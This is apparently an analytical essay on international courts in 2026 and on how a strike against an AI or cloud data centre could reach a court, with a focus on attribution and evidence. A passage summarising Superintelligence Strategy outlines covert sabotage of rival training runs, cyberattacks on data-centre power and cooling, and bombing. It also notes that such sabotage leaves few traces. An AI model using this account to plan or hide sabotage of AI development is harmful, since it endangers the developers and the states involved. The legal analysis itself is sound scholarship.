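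The South China Sea award became a focal point for China's neighbours, several of which now argue from the position that no island in the Spratlys has an exclusive economic zone. They could do this without China's agreement, but they needed their own reason to prefer that position, which was that it gave them more sea. A focal point has less effect on the losing state, which does not want to coordinate on that result.

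The campaign against the award also took China some effort. A 2016 essay on the website China-US Focus argued that Beijing's diplomatic blitz confirmed the decision's importance, and that finding supporters such as Russia and Cambodia was "not free". A sceptic could fairly answer that a great power can sustain such efforts for a long time, as China has now done for ten years.

Later judges can also build on a ruling that the losing state rejects. In *Oil Platforms* the ICJ cited its 1986 Nicaragua judgment for the rule that only the gravest uses of force count as an armed attack, and applied that rule to the United States. Judges in the Maldives case similarly relied on the Chagos opinion. But they can do this only if a later dispute reaches a court, which is the hardest part for anyone with a complaint against a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

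Finally, a ruling can help a state in negotiations. The Netherlands did not get the full sum for the *Arctic Sunrise*, but the award gave it a figure to bargain from and Russia a reason to close the matter. The award's influence is hard to separate from other motives, since both governments had larger disputes at the time. A small state may also have to accept little for its claim, as Nicaragua did in 1991 when it needed American aid.

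### Selective support for courts in 2026

The United States, China and Russia do not reject all international courts. In 2026 the American government used or praised some courts while attacking another.

On 12 March the United States filed a declaration of intervention in *South Africa v. Israel*, the case in which South Africa accuses Israel of genocide in Gaza. Namibia, Hungary and Fiji filed theirs the same day, according to the Centre for International Law. Under Article 63 of the ICJ Statute, an intervening state is bound by the court's interpretation of the treaty. The United States has closed most of the routes by which other states could sue it at the ICJ, but here it offered to be bound by the court's interpretation of the Genocide Convention. It took little risk, because an intervening state does not become a party and the judges cannot order it to do anything. Israel is also a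 close American ally and would benefit from a strict definition of genocide.

In July the United States joined thirteen other governments in calling the South China Sea award binding. The same month it began a campaign against the International Criminal Court (ICC), a separate court in The Hague that tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. In a South China Morning Post column, *America declares international law for thee but not for me*, Lo (2026) asks why a tribunal that rules against a state threatens its sovereignty any less than the ICC does.

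The United States can partly defend its position by pointing to consent. China consented to arbitration when it joined the law of the sea convention, whereas the United States never joined the ICC, which claims jurisdiction over Americans accused of crimes on the territory of its members. But the United States also rejected the Nicaragua judgment after the ICJ had found that it had consented to the court's jurisdiction. Its position seems to depend at least as much on who is losing as on who consented.

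On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a short joint declaration. Xinhua published the full text as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House titled it *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the third point, the leaders recognised the "paramount importance" of "the principle of state consent and respect for immunities of State officials" and agreed that "the International Criminal Court and other similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction".

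The declaration's immediate target is fairly clearly the ICC. Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against ‘abusing its jurisdiction’* (2026) notes that the court has had a warrant out for Putin since 2023, and the declaration does not mention the war in Ukraine. The phrase "other similar bodies" is vaguer. It most naturally means other criminal courts, since the same sentence refers to the immunity of officials. One example is the special tribunal that Ukraine and its European supporters are setting up to try the crime of aggression. That reading would exclude the ICJ, which hears only disputes between states.

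Still, the principle of consent applies to the ICJ as much as to any criminal court. The United States invoked it against the Nicaragua judgment, China against the South China Sea award, and Russia against the order to suspend its invasion. In each case the judges had found consent and the government disagreed. The declaration does not say who decides when a court has abused its jurisdiction. If each state decides for itself, the three leaders' position shares the main weakness of China's argument that the award is void. China could also quote the declaration the next time the United States calls that award binding, though the United States could reply that China did consent.

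The declaration creates no legal duties, and nothing in it challenges courts whose jurisdiction a state accepts. It matters politically because three permanent members that disagree about most rulings can now cite the same sentence against the next one.

### India and Myanmar

Governments without a permanent seat on the UN Security Council behave in similar ways. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". The 1960 treaty divides the rivers that flow from India into Pakistan and provides for a neutral expert to settle technical disputes and a court of arbitration to settle legal ones.

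India itself had asked for the neutral expert, in a dispute over two of its hydropower projects. After suspending the treaty, it asked him to halt the case indefinitely. The Centre for International Law reports that he refused and held a meeting in Vienna in November 2025 without India. He expects to give a final decision around the end of January 2027. India also stayed away from the court of arbitration, which it has never recognized. On 15 May 2026, the arbitrators reportedly ruled that India cannot suspend the treaty on its own.

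Narendra Modi's government had accepted a serious defeat in 2014, when a law of the sea tribunal gave Bangladesh about three-quarters of the disputed waters in the Bay of Bengal. It wanted better relations with Bangladesh then, but in 2025 it wanted to punish Pakistan. India's relations with each opponent probably explain its different responses better than its power, which had if anything grown.

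Myanmar is much weaker than India and took a full part in its own case, including nearly three weeks of hearings in January 2026. On 19 November the ICJ ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, the court's first such finding against a state. It ordered Myanmar to prosecute suspects, let refugees return safely and pay compensation. The next day a government spokeswoman called the decision unfair because it was not unanimous, according to ABC News' *Myanmar dismisses the UN court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). She also appealed to what "major world leaders" had said about "political bodies" similar to the ICJ, Reuters reported in *Myanmar calls ICJ ruling on genocide 'unfair'* (2026). She may have been referring to the Shenzhen declaration of the day before, which would mean that a smaller government was using it against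 the ICJ within a day.

President Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army during the 2017 killings, told his cabinet on 25 November that Myanmar would act as a responsible country should but would not meet requirements "it considered inappropriate". He did not say which ones, according to Newslaundry's *Myanmar vows to defy ‘inappropriate’ measures in Rohingya genocide ruling* (2026). He stopped short of calling the judgment void, which leaves him room to carry out the less demanding parts.

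Myanmar cannot veto a Security Council resolution, but China and Russia are close to its government and could veto one on its behalf. A weak state with the right allies can therefore have much of the protection that a permanent member has. Myanmar may also be unable to carry out part of the order. An ethnic armed group, the Arakan Army, now controls most of the state from which the Rohingya fled (Frontier Myanmar, *Myanmar won't comply with 'inappropriate' parts of genocide ruling*, 2026), so the government could not bring them all home even if it wanted to. Compensation will be a fairer test of its willingness to comply. Myanmar has two years to propose an amount and a method of payment, and the judges will then decide whether the offer is enough.

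## How a strike on an AI facility could reach a court

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Soon afterwards a drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, describe these strikes as probably the first direct military attack on a big American cloud company. They also report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. Much less is public about those bombings.

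The drones started fires and cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did more damage. Banking and delivery apps stopped working in the UAE. In April a second group of Amazon's buildings in Bahrain failed, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September Amazon said that it could not restore anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

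In July, after fighting resumed, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody confirmed this at the time (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), but satellite images supported it by the end of the month (The New York Sun, *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims*, 2026).

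These were general cloud data centres, which can run AI systems alongside bank records and shopping apps. Iranian state television said that the Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. In March, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* found no public evidence that any armed force was using them. In April, Iran threatened a site built specifically for AI, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE project in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and several partners are backing.

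### The legal response so far

In *Resolution 2817 (2026)* of 11 March, the UN Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan, called them a "breach of international law" and demanded that they stop. Thirteen members voted in favour, including the United States and Bahrain, both involved in the fighting. China and Russia abstained. The resolution does not mention the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and Iran's ambassador called it a "blatant misuse" of the Council, according to Khaleej Times' *UN Security Council passes resolution demanding Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026).

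The resolution would help a Gulf state in court. The Council described Iran's actions as "armed attacks", the term on which the right of self-defence depends, and deplored the deliberate targeting of "critical civilian infrastructure". But the resolution did not mention data centres, compensation or any court, and a Council finding does not give judges jurisdiction. Two weeks later the UN Human Rights Council agreed by consensus to demand compensation (TRENDS's *Between Norm and Protection*), but it cannot make Iran pay.

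In May the UAE set up a committee under its attorney general to collect evidence of Iran's attacks and assess the human, material and economic damage (The National's *UAE sets up national committee to document Iranian violations against country*, 2026). The committee can call on foreign experts and gather technical and engineering reports. Its work is meant to support legal action at home and abroad (Dawn's *UAE to document Iran attacks to support legal bid*, 2026). In November the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies, demanded full compensation from Iran (Massoud's *GCC demands Iran pay full compensation for attacks on Gulf states*, 2026). By early December, no Gulf government appeared to have taken Iran to an international court.

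In March, Iran wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the UAE owed it compensation for letting American forces attack from Emirati territory (Reuters, 2026). An Iranian judicial official said in November that Iran's lawsuits against Gulf states rest on the same ground (AFP, *Iran seeks $290 billion in damages against the US*, 2026). The official also said that some of the lawsuits are in international courts (Israel National News), but it is hard to see which international court would have jurisdiction.

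### Optional clause declarations

If the host state and its attacker both had optional clause declarations, the host could sue the attacker directly for breaking the ban on force. Congo sued Uganda this way in 1999, without having to rely on a trade treaty or an allegation of genocide, and in 2005 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that Uganda's invasion was unlawful.

This route is not available for the Gulf strikes. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists no declaration by the UAE, and the United Nations texts include none by Bahrain. Iran made a declaration on 26 June 2023, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Islamic Republic of Iran files a declaration recognizing the compulsory jurisdiction* (2023). But it accepted jurisdiction "only in relation to" certain listed disputes, beginning with the immunity of states and their property (International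 Court of Justice's *Iran, Islamic Republic of*). Iran used the declaration the next day to sue Canada, whose courts had allowed terrorism victims to claim Iranian assets. A dispute over an air strike is not about immunity, so a new declaration by the UAE would not help it sue Iran.

A government that fears an attack on its data centres should accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice well in advance. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999. Yugoslavia signed a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction on 25 April and sued ten NATO members four days later. The declaration covered only disputes arising after it was signed, probably to avoid suits over Yugoslavia's earlier wars. The judges refused to order a halt to the bombing, partly because they thought the dispute had begun with the first raids in March. Britain and Spain had a further defence, because their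 declarations exclude any state that accepted the court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before suing. The court dismissed the last eight cases in 2004, on the ground that Yugoslavia had not been a UN member in 1999 and had no right to use the court.

Military reservations block cases between many of the remaining pairs of states. India excludes disputes connected with hostilities, armed conflict or self-defence, and Pakistan adopted a similar exclusion in 2017. If either bombed the other's data centres, neither could use the optional clause to sue. Pakistan had already tried this route over a naval aircraft that India shot down in August 1999, but the ICJ dismissed the case because India also excludes disputes with other Commonwealth members.

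### Commercial treaties

The United States has ended its Treaty of Amity with Iran, but it still has older commercial treaties that contain ICJ clauses with several allies, including Germany, Japan, Italy and the Netherlands. Each treaty binds only the two countries that signed it. The United States has no such treaty with China or Russia, and none seems to exist between Iran and the UAE.

If a commercial treaty did apply, the host state would have to connect the strike to something the treaty protects. Iran lost *Oil Platforms* because the installations were not supplying the American market when the US navy attacked them. A host state might have a stronger claim if its data centre was selling computing to customers in the attacking country at the time of the strike. In 1996 the judges read "commerce" in the Iranian treaty broadly enough to include activities connected with buying and selling,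 though no court has decided whether this covers cloud services. The claim would be weak if the site only trained a model for the host country's own use. If the site did serve foreign customers, the state would need records identifying them, which the strike might have destroyed.

Ukraine used the Genocide Convention to bring a case about Russia's invasion to the ICJ. The UAE could not do the same after an Iranian strike, even if Iran claimed to be stopping a genocide. When the UAE joined the convention, it made a reservation rejecting the clause that lets states take disputes to the ICJ, so it can't use that clause to sue other states, and they can't use it to sue the UAE. In May 2025 the court removed Sudan's genocide case against the UAE from its list because of that reservation.

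### The Terrorist Bombings Convention

On a first reading, the International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings (1997) fits a data centre well. It criminalises setting off an explosive in an "infrastructure facility" to cause extensive destruction and major economic loss. The definition includes privately owned facilities that provide services to the public, such as communications. Under Article 20, a state can take a dispute to the ICJ if negotiation fails and the two sides cannot organise an arbitration within six months. About 170 states have joined the convention.

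But the convention is aimed at terrorists, and Article 19(2) excludes both what armed forces do during an armed conflict, which the law of war governs, and what a state's military forces do on official duty, so far as other rules of international law apply. Either exclusion would probably cover a drone strike by the Revolutionary Guards. Iran is also not a party, and the United States and China rejected the ICJ clause when they joined.

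The treaty is useful when a government pays outsiders to plant a bomb. A hired criminal is not under the formal command of an army, so Article 19(2) does not apply to him. The host state could complain that the other government had failed to stop the preparations, prosecute or extradite the bomber, or help with the investigation. Russia is a party and does not appear to have excluded Article 20.

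Ukraine's suit against Russia over terrorism financing suggests how limited a victory might be. That treaty has much the same structure, and in 2019 the judges held that it did not cover financing by a state itself. It did require states to act against individual financiers, including their own officials, and Ukraine won only on Russia's failure to investigate. A European state suing over a bombed data centre might likewise prove that Russia had protected the bombers without getting a ruling on whether Russia had sent them.

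### Civil aviation treaties

Two aviation treaties have court clauses. One is the Montreal Convention of 1971, which deals with sabotage against civil aviation. Its Article 14 sends disputes to the ICJ after negotiation and a failed attempt at arbitration. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain used it to sue Iran in 2023 over the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in 2020. The convention also covers damage to air navigation facilities that is likely to endanger flights. A data centre that ran air traffic control might count as such a facility, but an ordinary one does not.

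The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, binds nearly every state, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and the UAE. Article 3(c) also forbids a state's military aircraft from flying over another country without permission. Under Article 84, a state can bring a dispute about the convention to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, and the loser can appeal to the ICJ. An ICAO Council member may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party, even if it is a permanent member of the Security Council.

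A host state could therefore argue that an attack drone is a military aircraft and that its flight to the data centre broke Article 3(c). Nobody seems to have tried this after a strike on a building. An aircraft is usually defined as a machine held up by the reactions of the air, which includes a winged drone but not a ballistic missile. The attacker would call the complaint an abuse of an aviation treaty. The ICJ rejected a similar objection in 2020. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had argued that closing their airspace to Qatar's planes was part of a much wider quarrel, but the court let the Council hear Qatar's complaint.

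Article 89 is a bigger obstacle because, under it, the convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of states involved in a war. Just Security argues that Iran's strikes began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain, so Iran could rely on this article. A claim under the convention would be stronger after a single strike in peacetime, though the attacker might still reply that its strike had started a war. Even if the claim succeeded, the court would rule only on unauthorised flight, and the destroyed data centre would hardly matter.

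### The law of the sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) does not cover a data centre on land, but it often covers the cables that connect the centre to its users, and it covers the ships that lay or repair them. The United States has not joined the convention, and Iran and the UAE signed it without ratifying it, so it could help bring a case only between other states, such as Russia and a country on the Baltic.

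UNCLOS gives every state the right to lay cables on the seabed beyond territorial waters. Article 113 requires each state to make it an offence for its ships or nationals to break a cable deliberately or through negligence. Because this is a duty to pass and apply a criminal law, a court might not read it as a ban on cable-cutting by the state itself. In December 2024 Finland seized the *Eagle S*, a Cook Islands-flagged tanker carrying Russian oil, on suspicion of cutting Baltic cables with its anchor. A Helsinki court dismissed the criminal case in October 2025 because the cables lay outside Finnish territorial waters.

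To sue Russia, a coastal state would have to prove that Russia had directed the ship. Russia could then invoke the exception for military activities, which it claimed when it joined the convention. If Russia denied any involvement, it would find the exception harder to use, as China did at Mischief Reef. The coastal state would then need strong evidence that Russia was responsible but that the operation was not military. It might be able to show both if a civilian agency had hired the crew.

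### Consent after the attack

The attacker can always agree to a case afterwards. Albania did so almost by accident. In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off the Albanian coast, and 44 sailors died. The Security Council recommended that both countries take the dispute to the ICJ, but Britain filed alone. Albania protested in a letter that also said it was prepared to appear, and in 1948 the judges held that the letter amounted to consent.

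Modern governments have better lawyers and are unlikely to repeat Albania's mistake, but they might accept a court's jurisdiction deliberately if each side has something to gain. The UAE wants compensation for the bombing, and Iran wants compensation for the use of Emirati territory, so they could in principle sign a special agreement covering both claims. But each would risk losing, and the UAE would have to argue in public about what American forces did from its bases.

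A claims commission, which two governments set up to decide many claims from a war, fits the situation better. It can consider thousands of losses, including companies' losses, and it usually comes with a peace agreement that gives both sides other things they want. Eritrea and Ethiopia created one in December 2000. In 2005 it rejected Eritrea's claim over the bombing of the Hirgigo power station, because most of its members considered the plant a military objective even though it was not yet operating. A future commission could face the same question about an unfinished AI site such as Stargate UAE. The Eritrea-Ethiopia commission eventually awarded each country more than $160 million, but neither seems to have paid.

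The commission for Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait had paid about $52 billion to governments, companies and individuals by 2022, funded by a levy on Iraqi oil exports. The Security Council had imposed the scheme on a defeated country, without needing a friendly settlement. It could do the same to Iran only if China and Russia allowed it, and they did not vote for Resolution 2817, even though it asked Iran for no money. In December 2025, more than thirty states signed a treaty for a commission on damage in Ukraine, but Russia has not joined, so the problem of finding the money remains.

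Plans to rebuild Iran would complicate a voluntary commission for the Gulf. Under the June 2026 memorandum, Washington and its regional partners were to draw up the $300 billion reconstruction plan, according to AFP, so the Gulf states would have helped finance the country from which they are demanding compensation. A final deal could offset the compensation against the reconstruction money, in which case Amazon and its customers might receive nothing directly.

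### Human rights courts

The European Court of Human Rights can hear claims from the owner of a data centre as well as from people injured in a strike. Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' property, and claimants can sue the attacking government directly. But the convention binds only members of the Council of Europe, which include Britain, France and Turkey. Russia left the organisation in 2022, and the court can hear cases against it only over events up to September of that year.

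The court has also been reluctant to judge air strikes abroad. In April 1999 NATO bombed the building of Serbia's state broadcaster in Belgrade, killing sixteen people. A survivor and relatives of the dead brought a complaint, *Banković*, which the judges unanimously rejected in 2001. The convention protects only people within a state's "jurisdiction", and the judges held that people under a bombing raid were not within that of the attacking states. In July 2025 the court took a wider view of jurisdiction and held Russia responsible for unlawful military attacks in Ukraine. A company that lost a data centre to a British or French strike could cite that judgment, but it is quite uncertain whether it would extend to one isolated strike on a building that hurt nobody.

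### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people, so the host state could not use it to obtain a ruling against the attacking state. The relevant offence would be intentionally attacking civilian objects, under Article 8(2)(b)(ii) of the court's statute. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. Those strikes are fairly close to an attack on computing infrastructure. Russia has not handed over any of the four.

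The ICC can normally act if the crime took place on a member's territory or a member's national committed it. The UAE, Bahrain, Iran, Israel and the United States are not members, so the court has no jurisdiction over the data centre strikes on either side. Under Article 12(3), the UAE could accept the court's jurisdiction for this war, including past events, without joining. The prosecutor could then also investigate what Emirati and American forces did from Emirati territory. The UAE is unlikely to accept jurisdiction while the United States is campaigning against the court.

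Nearly all EU countries are members of the ICC, so the court would have jurisdiction over a Russian strike on a data centre in most of Europe. The law of war would apply from the first attack, even if there were no earlier conflict. However, the prosecutor could not charge Russian leaders with the crime of aggression, because the court's statute exempts nationals of non-members such as Russia. A trial would therefore cover the choice of target and the harm to civilians, but not whether Russia had any right to attack.

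### Why the owner usually sues the host state

Amazon owned the damaged facilities, but it has no easy way to sue Iran. National courts generally grant a foreign state immunity for the acts of its armed forces, as the ICJ confirmed in a 2012 case between Germany and Italy. American law makes an exception for states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, including Iran. That exception mainly covers deaths and injuries from a few kinds of crime, such as hostage-taking, so it does not fit damage to a data center well.

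Foreign investors can also seek arbitration under an investment treaty, in which two governments promise to protect each other's investors and agree in advance that those investors may bring claims. Each government's promise covers only investments in its own territory. A treaty between the United States and Iran, if one existed, would protect American property in Iran but not in Bahrain. That would change only if Iran occupied the territory where the property stood. Several tribunals have ordered Russia to compensate Ukrainian companies for property it took in Crimea, because it controlled the peninsula at the time. Russia has refused to pay, so the companies have had to pursue its assets in other countries.

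The owner is therefore left with a claim against the state that was attacked. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* explains that the United States has had an investment treaty with Bahrain since 2001 but has none with the UAE. Amazon might still have a claim against the UAE if it owned the facilities through a subsidiary in a third country that has an investment treaty with the UAE. Amazon would need to have set up that structure before the dispute was foreseeable, because tribunals treat later rearrangements as an abuse.

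#### War-loss clauses

Article 4 of the treaty with Bahrain covers war losses. If Bahrain compensates anyone for war damage, it must treat American investors at least as well as local and other foreign investors in a similar position. Bahrain would breach this rule if it paid a local bank for a ruined data hall but refused to pay Amazon for similar damage. The rule does not require Bahrain to compensate anyone, however.

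Bahrain must also pay if its own forces requisition an investment, or destroy it when the situation does not require it. This clause does not cover damage by Iranian drones. It could apply if a Bahraini interceptor missed its target and fell on the building, but a tribunal would probably regard air defence as necessary during a raid.

Leeds Beckett University concludes that Bahrain does not have to compensate Amazon unless it caused or contributed to the damage, which is correct under Article 4. But American investment treaties of this type also promise "full protection and security", and a host state can break that promise by failing to protect a site from a third party.

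#### AAPL v. Sri Lanka

The leading case on both promises is *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd v. Sri Lanka* (*AAPL*), which in 1990 produced the first arbitration award based on an investment treaty. AAPL, a Hong Kong company, owned almost half of a shrimp farm in eastern Sri Lanka. In January 1987 security forces attacked Tamil rebels in the area. The farm was destroyed and more than twenty of its staff died. AAPL claimed about $8 million.

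AAPL argued that "full protection and security" made the government liable for any damage, whoever was to blame. The tribunal held that the promise requires only due diligence, meaning the care one could reasonably expect of a government in the circumstances. AAPL's claim under the war-loss clause also failed, because it could not prove that government troops had destroyed the farm.

The tribunal still ruled for the claimant, by two votes to one, because it found that Sri Lanka had not taken reasonable precautions before the operation. The company had been willing to cooperate, and the authorities could have asked it to remove employees they suspected of helping the rebels. Sri Lanka had to pay $460,000 plus interest, a small fraction of the claim.

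By this standard, Amazon would have a poor case over the first strikes on Bahrain, because they came within days of the start of the war and no air defence stops every drone. A claim over later damage could be stronger. In 2017 the tribunal in *Ampal v. Egypt* excused Egypt for early attacks on a gas pipeline in Sinai but found it liable after it had repeatedly failed to protect the line. Iran publicly threatened American technology companies in the spring of 2026, so Bahrain had a warning before the missile strike that Iran claimed in July. By then, however, Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline for months, so the company had less left to lose.

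An investor could also argue that the host state had made the site a target. Moffet and Travers think governments should keep military computing physically separate from civilian data centres. If a host state ran its army's targeting software in a commercial building without telling the owner, a tribunal might well find that the state had failed to exercise due diligence. An owner that had sold the army that service would be in a much weaker position.

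Investor arbitration has the advantage that host states usually can and do pay. But a country that has just been bombed may have to compensate a foreign company while the attacker pays nothing. The host state could try to recover the money later through a claims commission, if one were created.

### Which route fits which pair of states

The table gives the best route to a binding decision for several pairs of states. It includes the attacker's consent after the strike only where no other route is a serious prospect.

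| Attacker and host state | Best available route | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States attacks China | None for the strike itself; perhaps an ICAO complaint | Covers only the unauthorised flight |
| China attacks the United States | None for the strike itself; perhaps an ICAO complaint | Covers only the unauthorised flight |
| Iran attacks the UAE | A claims commission in a peace deal | Iran must agree |
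| UAE attacks Iran | A claims commission in a peace deal | The UAE must agree |
| United States attacks Iran | Iran–United States Claims Tribunal | Slow, and the pledge on intervention may not bind |
| Russia openly attacks an EU member | No route against Russia; ICC for individuals | Russia will not surrender suspects |
| Russia hires saboteurs in an EU member | Terrorist Bombings Convention | Covers prevention and punishment, not the attack itself |
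| Iran attacks an American-owned site in Bahrain | Amazon against Bahrain, under the investment treaty | Amazon must prove a lack of care |
| China attacks an American-owned site in Japan | None for the strike itself; perhaps an ICAO complaint by Japan | Covers only the unauthorised flight |
| United States attacks Germany or Japan | ICJ, under a commercial treaty | Needs a link to protected trade |

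American ownership of a facility in a third country does little to help a case reach court. The United States may take up the claim of an American company, but in *Barcelona Traction* (1970) the ICJ held that a company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, not that of its shareholders. If an American company's Japanese subsidiary owned the building, the claim would belong to Japan. Even if the American parent owned the building directly, the United States would need some form of consent to jurisdiction from the attacker, and it has given up most of the treaties that might have provided it.

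The two countries with the most advanced AI industries therefore have almost no way to take each other to court over a strike. Treaty reservations are reciprocal, so each country's own reservations also prevent it from using some of these routes. The ICJ would be most accessible if the United States bombed a close ally, which is the least likely case in the table. A smaller host state that could not sue could still ask the General Assembly to seek an advisory opinion.

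## What a court could establish and order after a strike

If a host state found a route to a court and sued its attacker, how much the judges could do would depend on the kind of attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a well-known forecast, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to start with secret attacks. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would threaten every other state, whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

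In Superintelligence Strategy, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how a state might escalate against a rival's AI project. Spies first find out what the rival is building. Hackers or insiders then secretly sabotage the training run, the weeks or months of computing in which a model learns from data, so that the finished model performs badly. The three compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. If covert sabotage fails, the state might launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre, though they think bombing is probably unnecessary.

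For deterrence to work, they argue, each side must know that the other is ready to do this. But they also recommend attacks that leave few signs of intrusion. A court could therefore find it easy to prove that a state threatened an attack but very hard to prove that it carried one out.

### Proving who did it

A court may need little other proof of who carried out a strike if the attacker has claimed it, because judges give particular weight to official statements that count against the speaker's own side. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for example, claimed the July 2026 missile attack on Amazon's site in Bahrain.

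The classic precedent for secret attacks is Britain's suit against Albania at the International Court of Justice over the Corfu Channel mines. Britain argued mainly that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships at the port of Šibenik a few days before the explosions. The court sent naval experts to check, and decided that his account did not prove where the mines had ended up. It wrote in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) that such a grave charge "would require a degree of certainty that has not been reached here", and it never found out who laid the mines.

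Britain won anyway, by eleven votes to five, because the judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield. A state controls its own territory, so a foreign victim often cannot get direct proof of what happened there. The judges therefore let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and it later protested against the British minesweeping but not against the minefield. The court's experts also ran a blacked-out boat past the coast on a moonless night, and people at an Albanian lookout post clearly saw and heard it. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours. Milovan Zoričić, the Yugoslav judge, dissented, pointing out that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that day.

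Albania was liable because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. A host state that traced an intrusion to servers in a rival country, but not to its government, could make the same argument. It would have to prove that the rival government knew, since the judges also held that control of territory is not enough by itself. That would be much harder than in 1949, because the minelayers had to pass within 500 metres of Albania's coast, while hackers can work through computers in several countries whose governments know nothing about it.

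The Nicaragua case shows how judges can attribute a covert operation to an intelligence agency. President Reagan said on television that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the harbour mines, but the International Court of Justice found in its 1986 merits judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, that he had authorised the mining and that people paid and instructed by an American agency had laid them. The judges relied partly on a report in the Senate that the CIA's director had told a committee that Reagan had approved the mining. They also held the United States responsible for several raids on ports and oil installations, based partly on an apparent CIA document in the *Wall Street Journal* that the administration had not denied.

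Much of this evidence existed because Congress and American newspapers had investigated the operation. A government with no independent legislature or press would leave far less for an applicant to find. The judges accepted press reports as support for other evidence but not as proof on their own, and they gave many articles repeating one source no more weight than the source itself.

Identifying the person who did the damage may not be enough to hold a state responsible either. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a study by Chinese and European experts published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, sets out the rules for linking that person to a government. If an intelligence service instructs an employee of an AI company to corrupt a training run, the state is responsible. If the state only gives a hacking group money, tools or shelter, the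 group's attacks are not the state's acts. For cases in between, most lawyers and courts require effective control, the test under which the International Court of Justice did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' atrocities. The state must control the particular operation from start to finish and be able to stop it.

A minority prefers a looser test for organised armed groups, which requires only that a state support a group and help plan its activities. The experts see why this test appeals to victims of hacking, but they do not think it is the law yet. Many hacker groups are also too loosely organised to meet it.

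No state appears to have brought a cyber operation before an international court, so nobody knows how strictly judges would apply these rules. International courts admit almost any evidence, but states are reluctant to reveal how they got it, as the international lawyer Yaël Ronen points out. An intercepted message might settle the case, but if a state showed it to the court, the other side would learn which of its systems was compromised.

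An attacker that tries to justify its attack makes it easier for the applicant to prove who carried it out. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the American plea of self-defence amounted to recognition that at least some of the acts were American. A government that sabotages an AI project to prevent a catastrophe would therefore have to choose between denying the sabotage and defending it.

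### Proving what the target was

To win its case, a host state that had kept a training site secret would have to show the court what the machines were doing, how far the training had got and what the attack destroyed. Its opponent, probably the rival it had been hiding the site from, would normally receive the same documents as the court.

If the sabotage was subtle, the host would first have to prove that it happened. Training results are hard to predict even without interference, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, and this makes sabotage easier to hide. A model might perform poorly because of sabotage, poor data or an ordinary software fault. The developer could repeat the run with clean data and compare the results, but that could cost as much as the first attempt.

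The judges can ask for missing documents, but a government that refuses may face little consequence. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court would not draw conclusions from the refusal beyond what the ships had done. In Bosnia's genocide case, the court declined to ask Serbia for the blacked-out parts of its defence council's records.

A victim state may not seize evidence by force. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the mines from Albanian waters against Albania's wishes, arguing that someone might otherwise remove the proof. The judges unanimously held that this violated Albanian sovereignty, but they still used the evidence the navy had found. A host state that broke into an attacker's networks to identify the culprit might likewise win on that evidence but face a counter-claim over how it was obtained.

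An attacker would often argue that the data centre was helping an enemy's army. *Oil Platforms* suggests the attacker would have to prove this. Judges can look for radar or weapons on an oil platform, but in a cloud data centre a bank's accounts and an army's targeting software may run on identical machines in the same hall. Even an honest operator may not know what its customers are doing, because many encrypt their data. The attacker could repeat Britain's argument from 1949 and ask for more freedom to use circumstantial evidence because the host state controls the site.

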